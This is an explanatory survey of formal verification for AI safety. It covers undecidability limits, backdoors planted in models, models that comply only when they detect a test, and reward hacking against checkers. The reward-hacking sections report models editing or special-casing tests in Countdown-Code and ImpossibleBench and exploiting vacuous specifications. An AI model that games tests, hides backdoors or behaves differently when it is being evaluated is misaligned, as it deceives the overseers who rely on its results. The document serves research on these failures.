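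Omohundro replies that his proposal is much simpler. A committee or a government database would decide which sequences are safe and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would make only signed sequences. The specification would then concern digital signatures instead of the human body. This answers the objection to modelling biology, but the proof would show only that somebody approved the DNA as safe, and that approval could be mistaken.

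Ammann's proposal is more ambitious. She suggests guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let it in. This would need only a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane. It is another overapproximation, since it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities. It also wouldn't cover every case. Dickson mentions DNA that somebody inserts directly into a human cell, which wouldn't need a protein to get in.

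A proof about a DNA machine also has to apply to the machine someone actually uses. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that it has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Omohundro proposes secure hardware that detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for linking a proof to a particular system, but agrees that users would still have to trust the hardware.

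Even with a perfect theory, a prediction needs to start from the current state of the world. Dickson doubts that anyone could gather enough data. In 2024, scientists working with Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same resolution, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

In a discussion of chaotic systems, Omohundro gives the example of a weight on an ideal spring, whose total energy stays constant. If the spring's stiffness is k and the starting energy is at most E, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, which is 1 metre when E = 1 joule and k = 2 newtons per metre. The proof requires only an upper limit on the starting energy, not the exact starting position and speed. Ammann argues more generally that complete data are essential for exact predictions but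 often unnecessary for showing that a quantity stays within a limit.

This is a good answer for springs, and perhaps for electricity grids, but it is much less convincing for people. Nobody knows of a conserved quantity that limits what a person will do after reading a chatbot's answer, and Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individuals do. She recommends it for areas with well-developed science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. Dickson's conclusion about misinformation therefore holds, but it doesn't count against those narrower uses.

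### Competing with unverified AI

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal methods as part of a wider set of safety measures but objects to treating them as a substitute for the rest. He argues that a network with a few billion parameters is already far too large for verification tools, and that introducing a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

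Omohundro would let an untrusted AI produce both an answer and a proof that the answer meets a precise specification. Anyone could then check the proof with little computation, without trusting the AI or searching its network for dangerous thoughts, so the size of the network would not be an obstacle. The approach doesn't resolve the objection about the world model, which any proof about physical effects still needs.

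Hatfield-Dodds also considers the proposal to use AI only as a tool for building verified software, in place of more general systems. He thinks this would be uncompetitive, because explicit software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks it would be unstable, because somebody could turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries it for the best action, sends the answer to a robot and repeats.

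Omohundro's arrangement partly answers the first objection, because developers could still use machine learning to find answers. Ammann adds that developers can reuse a world model and specification with successive AI systems, which spreads the work of building them. For tasks such as writing code to a precise specification, checking might therefore take little effort compared with the benefit. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to most requests to a general assistant, because they have no formal specification, and a company that answered only requests with one would have a much less useful product.

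To guard against a tool becoming an agent, Omohundro would put the safeguards in the equipment instead of the AI. A robot or laboratory machine would carry out an instruction only if it came with a proof that the instruction obeyed the rules, whether a person or a loop had sent it. He thinks it is too late to control AI by restricting access to computers, noting that by 2024 a language model with 8 billion parameters could run on a $90 device. His plan would protect only equipment that had these safeguards, and he expects most owners to wait until after a major attack to replace their systems.

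### The programme and the evidence in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally focused on AI systems that control physical equipment. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA said it had stopped selecting a team for Technical Area 2, the programme's machine-learning work. It would instead expand Technical Area 1, which develops tools for mathematical modelling and proof, to cover more uses, including verifying software and hardware.

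ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes an updated plan from May 2026 that concentrates on these tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. The page still lists balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as possible demonstrations, along with secure software and hardware. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified work. The programme is also funding research into which kinds of system people can model formally and what they can specify and prove about them.

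This change of emphasis is consistent with part of Dickson's argument. A program is already a formal object, so proofs about software need much less physical modelling than proofs about power stations or viruses. But the change does not mean ARIA considers physical guarantees impossible, since it has kept physical systems among its possible demonstrations. Its plan describes what the agency hopes to build, so it is not yet evidence that the approach works at scale.

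Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification until it was dangerously capable. By the time Ammann replied in early 2025, AI systems had gone from solving 26 per cent of miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, to 63 per cent in about a year. The results on specification are less clear. Agarwal and colleagues found that language models can now formalise many short programming problems, but the models struggle with harder system descriptions, such as those that Bisharat and colleagues used. Neither study asked a model to describe the physical world.

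The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which an international group of researchers produced in 2025, treats strong guarantees for frontier AI systems as a research goal that developers cannot yet reach. Later evidence supports that judgement for the AI systems themselves. At VNN-COMP 2026, even the winning verifier left many questions about very small vision transformers unsettled. However, the development of Vibecheck suggests that AI can now help people build and verify ordinary software more quickly. A shield is ordinary software, so it should become easier to build, but its designers will still have to know the physical facts it depends on, such as how far a train can slide on wet rails.

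## What undecidability and complexity results rule out

Some limits on proof are unrelated to physics and apply even when the specification is exactly right and the system is a program the verifier can read in full.

The best-known undecidability result concerns the *halting problem*. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code. If H's answer is "stops", D loops for ever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own code, D stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

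*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends this to every *non-trivial* property of program behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Take the property "never opens the safe", and suppose that a procedure could decide it. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, one could write a new program with two steps:

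1. Run M on w without doing anything visible.
2. If that run ends, open the safe.

The new program is safe exactly when M never stops on w, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. The same proof works for any other non-trivial property. A program that runs forever and does nothing either has the property or lacks it, and step 2 then copies a program from the opposite group.

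The difficulty can arise in very short programs. The preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. No exception exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test.

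### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to finish on every program in a general-purpose language. It is still possible to prove properties of particular programs. For example, if a program contains no instruction that could open a safe, a verifier can establish from the code that the program will never open it.

The theorem also does not apply to some restricted classes of program. A feed-forward neural network, for example, performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a network with an L-bit input could in principle be run on all 2ᴸ inputs. The obstacle is the time this search would take, since deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete.

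A third option is to reject whatever the checker cannot prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside its core. Its checker rejects some harmless extensions, and their developers have to rewrite them.

Such checkers can work well on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. In 98.2 per cent of cases the methods settled whether the program was safe, and they were never wrong.

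### What finite evidence can confirm

Since 2025, several papers have applied these ideas to AI safety. Most are preprints, and some draw conclusions that their theorems don't support.

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Every verdict must come with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The programs may use any amount of time and memory. The table shows whether some set of rules could confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, without making mistakes.

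| Requirement | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program until it opens the safe confirms that it violates the first requirement. Comparing two runs may not confirm a violation of the second, because if only one run has published a value, the other may just be slower. These results follow from the definitions, and the paper's title is accurate. However, the paper's own experiments contradict the abstract's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good". The theorem shows only that no set of rules can clear every safe program.

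For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the checker fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and become unsafe, so a sound checker accepts none. The search never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

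A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict reached well before the limit is wrong for that program. A checker that is much faster on every program must therefore sometimes be wrong or answer "unknown".

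In the preprint *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar program to argue that no AI system can have all three qualities in the title. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

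In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the AI system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program always stops, the program loops for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can't give that answer, so the program stops. People who trust the system can use this argument to prove that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer.

The proof is valid, but its definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that people fail it too. Suppose a program waits for Alice to say whether it will stop, then loops for ever if she says yes and stops otherwise. A colleague who assumes that Alice is never wrong can prove that the program stops, but Alice can't say so without being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people can reason in ways no machine can, and they accept that looser definitions could allow all three qualities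 together. Their result means that a sound verifier must answer "unknown" about some programs that contain the verifier. This does no harm if the operator refuses to run those programs.

### Complexity results and their headlines

In the preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) seeks a limit on verification that depends on how much information a case contains. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have much higher complexity than a million zeros, which a short program can print. Here x encodes a case, which consists of one input to an AI system, the system's output and the policy that the output should obey.

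Hasan proves that a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form "x obeys the policy and K(x) is greater than n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first such statement and print its x. If the search takes 10,000 bits to write and n is a million, the whole program needs only a few dozen more bits to specify n. It would print x using far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the proven claim that K(x) is greater than a million.

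Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the system can't prove that K(x) is large but may still be able to prove that x complies. Suppose the policy requires a steering command between −1 and 1, and the input is a camera image with millions of random-looking pixels. The case has high complexity, but a verifier can certify it by checking that the command is in that range. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each case, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant cases would have no such proof in the formal system.

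The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that AI alignment contains a logical contradiction. One of its five main results is that verifying a policy's safety is *coNP-complete*. Roughly, a counterexample showing that a policy is unsafe is quick to check, but proving that no counterexample exists is as hard as any problem of this type. The result assumes that the system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a given set of inputs, and that safety means causing no catastrophe on any input.

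This is plausible, but like the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, it describes the hardest cases. A developer who can choose which system to build can look for one that is easier to verify.

Yao also shows that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all policies. A randomly chosen policy would almost never be safe, but a designer might still build a safe one easily. For example, networks in which one weight is exactly the negative of another also have measure zero, and an engineer can make one by setting the two weights.

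Yao argues that safe training involves a contradiction, since it would need examples that cover every rule, yet people use machine learning because they can't list every rule. But a rule can cover infinitely many cases without a list of examples, as the steering limit does. Yao's argument is stronger for requirements such as "avoid harm", which nobody knows how to state precisely. This specification problem would remain even if verification were easy.

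### Systems that change themselves

A proof about a program may not apply after the program rewrites itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, preprint) models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into a successor. Its main theorem on self-modification is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the successor has the same safety status as the original. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

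The theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, that a program that computes nothing counts as unsafe and stays unsafe, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can determine in advance whether a system known to be safe will remain safe, unless its behaviour has stopped changing.

The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the change deletes the answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe before the change. The conclusion can still hold for requirements such as "never open the safe". If a program that does nothing stays safe after the change while some other safe program becomes unsafe, no algorithm can predict the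 outcome for every safe program, because it could be used to solve the halting problem.

Even the repaired version assumes a rule that turns some safe program into an unsafe one. A designer could instead require a proof that the new program is safe before each change, and keep the old program if the proof fails. The theorem then doesn't apply, because safety carries over from each version to the next, as it does from step to step with a shield. The system's behaviour can still keep changing.

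Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI itself, which would then need its own supervisor. This is true of a supervisor that has to find every proof unaided, but a supervisor that only checks proofs supplied by the system can be a small program.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), another preprint, states that a gate can succeed over an unlimited series of changes only if its probabilities of accepting an unsafe change have a finite sum and its probabilities of accepting a good one have an infinite sum. A gate with a constant 1 per cent chance of accepting an unsafe change fails the first condition. After a thousand unsafe proposals, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having rejected them all. A sound proof checker meets the first condition because it never accepts an unsafe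 change. It meets the second only if the system keeps finding improvements that it can prove safe.

### What behaviour under test can establish

A model may behave differently when something in its input indicates a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, preprint) shows that, in this case, good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only during tests. The theorem assumes that the model can detect some signal of the test and is flexible enough to act on it, and that testers see only inputs and outputs.

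Santos-Grueiro also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to behave this way, using only ordinary fine-tuning. The model complied perfectly when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation, but less reliably when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that such models can exist, but not how often they arise by accident.

The paper's definition of verifiability is very demanding. It requires the test results to rule out every other possible model, and a single untested input prevents this even if the model can't recognise tests. If the model can recognise them, even a million successes may reveal little about its average failure rate in real use. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model, but doesn't claim that testing is useless.

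### Backdoors in a finished model

Inspecting a finished model may not be enough to verify it if someone else trained it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a *backdoor* in the model, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

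One version uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a component that changes the decision if the application contains a hidden valid signature. Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, so the altered model passes every practical test of its outputs. Someone who could read its code might still notice the added component.

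In a second version, the company tampers only with the random numbers that some training methods draw at the start. It chooses them so that they contain a hidden pattern, then runs the rest of the training honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data. The proof covers two simple kinds of network and assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It doesn't show that the same trick works on large language models.

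Sound verifiers can exist even when backdoors are undetectable. Suppose an honest training method always produces classifiers that no small input change can fool, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor that makes them vulnerable to such changes. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored classifiers. If it is also efficient, it can almost never certify the honest ones either, because its verdicts would otherwise distinguish the two. It is therefore useless for models trained in this way.

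The bank could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, and the proof doesn't help a bank that relies on the company to choose the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive a little further training. Randomised smoothing can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are.

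An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026, preprint) considers attackers who convey the secret rule to the model only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern. But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get them.

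### Building the system with its proof

The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that developers don't have to verify arbitrary programs. They can start from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, building the proof along with the system. Guaranteed safe AI is a version of this idea that adds a world model. Melo and colleagues point out that a finite set of parts and operations can produce infinitely many systems that all have the proven properties.

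One proposed method works with models that nobody can prove anything about. A *judge*, a program that encodes the specification, checks each output. If it rejects the output, the system returns a default that the judge is known to accept. The system therefore always returns an output that the judge accepts, provided that the model and the judge always stop.

Guaranteeing that a program stops is not enough to make its behaviour decidable, despite what the title of Melo and colleagues' paper implies. Pérez-Acle describes a family of programs that each take a number n, simulate another program for n steps and output 1 if it has stopped, or 0 otherwise. Every program in the family stops on every input, but a general method for deciding whether a program in the family always outputs 0 would solve the halting problem. Exhaustive checking requires a finite set of inputs as well as guaranteed stopping,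 and Melo and colleagues assume that neural networks have one. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite computers, but a developer needs a proof only for the system in use, and a new one when that system changes.

Some requirements can be provably met without giving up any safe behaviour. If a guard blocks every attempt by the Goldbach program to open the safe, the guarded program is provably safe. It also behaves exactly like the original if the conjecture is true. The same method works for any forbidden action that a guard can detect and stop in time. It doesn't work for the rule about secrets, because a guard that monitors one run can't observe what the program would have published with the other secret.

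Cruder checks reject more safe systems. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that accepts only systems with no forbidden action anywhere in their description, even in parts that never run. The rule accepted 71.9 per cent of all possible safe systems with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. An exact check was possible for systems this small, so the rule rejected safe systems because of its simplicity rather than because of undecidability.

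Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a judge slows the system and that default outputs may make it less accurate. A medical assistant that answers "consult a doctor" whenever the judge objects might satisfy its specification while helping almost nobody. They also acknowledge that the greatest difficulty is writing the judge.

Some evidence suggests that developers can keep such guarantees as a system grows. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a preprint, describes software whose self-improvement loop can only tighten its own restrictions. A program checks every case in a limited model to confirm that actions can't bypass the safety controls. The researchers also tested the program on deliberately broken models to confirm that it could detect failures. The central guarantees held through six further releases, one of which added a capability without needing any new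 guarantee. But the proof covers only the limited model, so the software could still have faults that the model leaves out.

### When optimisation makes the hard cases common

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions but missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program.

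A developer who concludes that 128 steps are enough could miss one of Pérez-Acle's designed programs, which counts down from a number d and opens the safe at step 2d + 3. With d = 63, it opens the safe at step 129, and with d = 500,000, it passes a test of a million steps. If opening the safe earns a reward and failing the test prevents deployment, selection favours programs that open it after the test ends. The optimiser can find them just by increasing d, without solving the halting problem.

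A sound checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe will reject an unsafe program even if the program delays its unsafe behaviour. Because of undecidability, the checker will also reject some safe, useful programs, but it won't accept an unsafe one.

These theorems also have little to do with the gap between a proxy and the true objective. The toy boat race has only three states, so a verifier could quickly settle every question about a policy, but with γ = 0.9 the highest-scoring policy would still circle in the lagoon.

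## Training and selecting systems against a formal checker

Developers can also train a system against a checker. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the reward comes from a program that runs unit tests, compares an answer with a known one or checks a formal proof. People then don't have to judge every answer, but the checker becomes part of the proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

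Three faults can make the reward differ from the true objective. The table illustrates them with a program that should return the largest number in a list. The weak specification in the table comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | Example | What can earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a false proof | A bug lets through a proof that the smallest number is the largest | A wrong program with an invalid proof |
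| The specification is weaker than the intent | The output only has to be 0 or more | A program that always returns 0, with a valid proof |
| The tests reject correct work | A test expects 5 for the list 5, 3, 7 | A program that treats that list as a special case |

Soundness rules out the false proof, but it doesn't help with a weak specification or a wrong test.

### Learned and sound checkers

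*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared a sound checker with a learned one under best-of-n sampling. Each task had a hidden four-step program in a language with six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate's true reward was the share of eight input–output examples that it reproduced. The sound checker ran the candidate on those examples. The learned checker was fitted to 1,000 random programs with known rewards, and it predicted a candidate's reward from its length and operations without running it.

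With one candidate, the average true reward was 0.08. As the number of candidates, n, grew to 2,048, selection with the sound checker steadily raised the average to 0.83. With the learned checker, true reward peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.10, although the checker's own scores kept rising.

The setting was very artificial. The sound checker's score was the true reward by definition, so it could not be wrong. The language allowed only about 46,000 programs, and the researchers deliberately made the learned checker crude. Even after the fall, the selected programs were slightly better than unselected ones.

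Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the experiment in a language with about ten billion programs. With a weak learned checker, true reward levelled off at about 0.18, although they had predicted another collapse. With a stronger learned checker, it kept rising to 0.36 at n = 4,096, 59 per cent of the reward achieved with the sound checker. A learned checker therefore wasted much of the extra search in both experiments, but reduced true reward only in the smaller one.

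A poor checker can make selection much less efficient even when it does no harm. If the checker's score and the true reward are jointly normal with correlation ρ, selection with that checker gains ρ times as much as selection with a sound one. With ρ = 0.5, selection needs about 3,000 candidates to match the gain from 16 with a sound checker.

Training puts more optimisation pressure on a checker than sampling does. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short Python problems for 400 steps, using different rewards.

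| Reward during training | Highest true reward | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned checker, never updated | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Learned checker, updated with test results for 10% of attempts | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Real tests on every attempt | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The fixed learned checker gave steadily higher scores to a model whose answers had shrunk to about 17 tokens of useless code. Regularly updating the checker prevented most of the damage with a tenth of the testing. Each setup was run only once. The run with real tests also ended well below its peak, so an accurate reward doesn't guarantee stable training, although a peak chosen from many noisy measurements will always somewhat overstate performance.

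*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar divergence in mathematics. After about 450 training iterations, the rewards from a fine-tuned checker diverged from the grades GPT-4o gave the same answers. Rewards from a rule-based checker and from a model without the fine-tuning stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. GPT-4o can also make mistakes, so its grades are only a better proxy for correctness.

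### Valid proofs of weak specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Both find much of each proof automatically, whereas Lean usually requires the author to supply more steps. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on writing programs with proofs from formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each model usually had five attempts per task.

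| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% |

The rates in the first column pool results from all nine models, so a developer with one model should expect lower rates. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. On the easier task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the best single model's success rate rose from 68 to 89 per cent in about a year. In formal mathematics, leading systems now solve over 90 per cent of the miniF2F benchmark, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

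Success here means that the proof is valid, but the benchmark's creators found that about a quarter of the specifications behind successful answers were too weak or badly translated.

The gap can be much larger. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method that writes programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those accepted had no postcondition. Dafny can prove that such a program stops and avoids errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that its answer is right.

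Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. Another 3.4 per cent had postconditions of their own, some of which may be useful, so the first figure slightly overstates the problem. The earlier method's example prompt contains no postcondition, so the models roughly followed the example they were given. It would be a mistake to summarise the result as "99 per cent verified".

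Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always links the proof to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, but faulty tests could explain some.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-source models using the Dafny verifier's verdicts as the reward. The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, and the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. Because the tasks and the training method both changed, comparing the two gains doesn't show how much of the first was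 spurious.

Models that also write the specification can score even more easily, because a vacuous specification always passes verification, while a serious one may fail. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, therefore gives no reward for trivial ones.

Reasoning tasks have the same weakness. When a model is asked to find the general rule behind some labelled examples, a checker that tests its answer only on those examples will also accept a list of their labels. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes shortcuts of this kind, which satisfy the checker without tampering with it.

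### Getting round the checker

Programmers often leave part of a proof unfinished, so Dafny and Lean let them assume a statement without proving it. Lean also lets them add axioms. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a model could use one to "prove" that a wrong program is correct. The proof checker would accept this proof as designed, and the model would be rewarded for a wrong program unless the developers reject unproved assumptions.

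Bursuc and colleagues rejected them and prevented the models from changing the specifications. They also guarded against a formatting trick that would have erased a specification from the file, although no model tried it. They based their checks on known ways to bypass a verifier and on the cheating they saw in their experiments, so a new trick might still have passed.

The checker may also have bugs, as several verifiers at VNN-COMP 2026 did. Even the small core program that checks every finished proof in a proof assistant could contain one. An optimiser needs to find only one such bug, and rewarding every accepted proof would then reinforce exploiting it.

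The checkers in ordinary training are often much cruder. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) discusses checkers that run only the visible tests or treat printed text as evidence that a program works. It proposes *fuzzing* each checker before training, which means running it on many generated inputs to see whether it accepts any it should reject. This removes common faults with little effort. But fuzzing is a form of testing, and training may produce an input the fuzzer never tried.

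A checker is even less reliable if the model can alter it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, was 1 if the answer solved the original puzzle.

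When the researchers trained eight models with the proxy reward, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. For those six, the researchers then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the models learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions passed the test, but 1.2 per cent did so by cheating. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96 per cent of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, so contaminated examples don't affect every model in the same way.

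The filter on o4-mini's solutions selected for success on the proxy, so it discarded honest failures and kept successful cheats. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats too, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated, and its true reward reached about 0.78. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning also helped. A strict instruction not to tamper reduced cheating, but the model also stopped solving the puzzles.

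Cheating also spread to other tasks. The researchers used another language model to judge which passing solutions on HumanEval were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be cheats rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent after it. The model now wrote the expected answers to visible tests into its programs instead of editing the tests. The judge agreed with human reviewers only moderately to substantially, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the judge's errors alone can't easily explain so large a rise.

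### Tasks with no honest solution

A pass rate of 80 per cent doesn't show how many of the passes were honest. On a task that nobody can pass honestly, every pass comes from gaming the test.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contains impossible tasks made from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software. In *one-off* tasks, one test expects a result that contradicts the written description. In *conflicting* tasks, two tests contradict each other. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged and stop if the tests were wrong.

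GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others followed the literal instruction not to edit them, but wrote programs that recognised particular tests or interfered with how the tests compared results.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the conditions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting it hand a task back to a person reduced its rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and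 the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

These results concern models from 2025 on tasks with no honest solution, so they don't show how often current models cheat on ordinary work.

Benchmarks can also contain nearly impossible tasks by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks that the model o3 often failed. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for.

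That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the set. If none of them could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail, recalled from the software's release notes, that the test required but the task description omitted. OpenAI found that every model it examined had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions.

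Passing one of these tasks is weaker evidence of gaming than passing one from ImpossibleBench. The faulty tests usually require details that the description omits but don't contradict it, so a model could pass by guessing the right name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classifies 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable.

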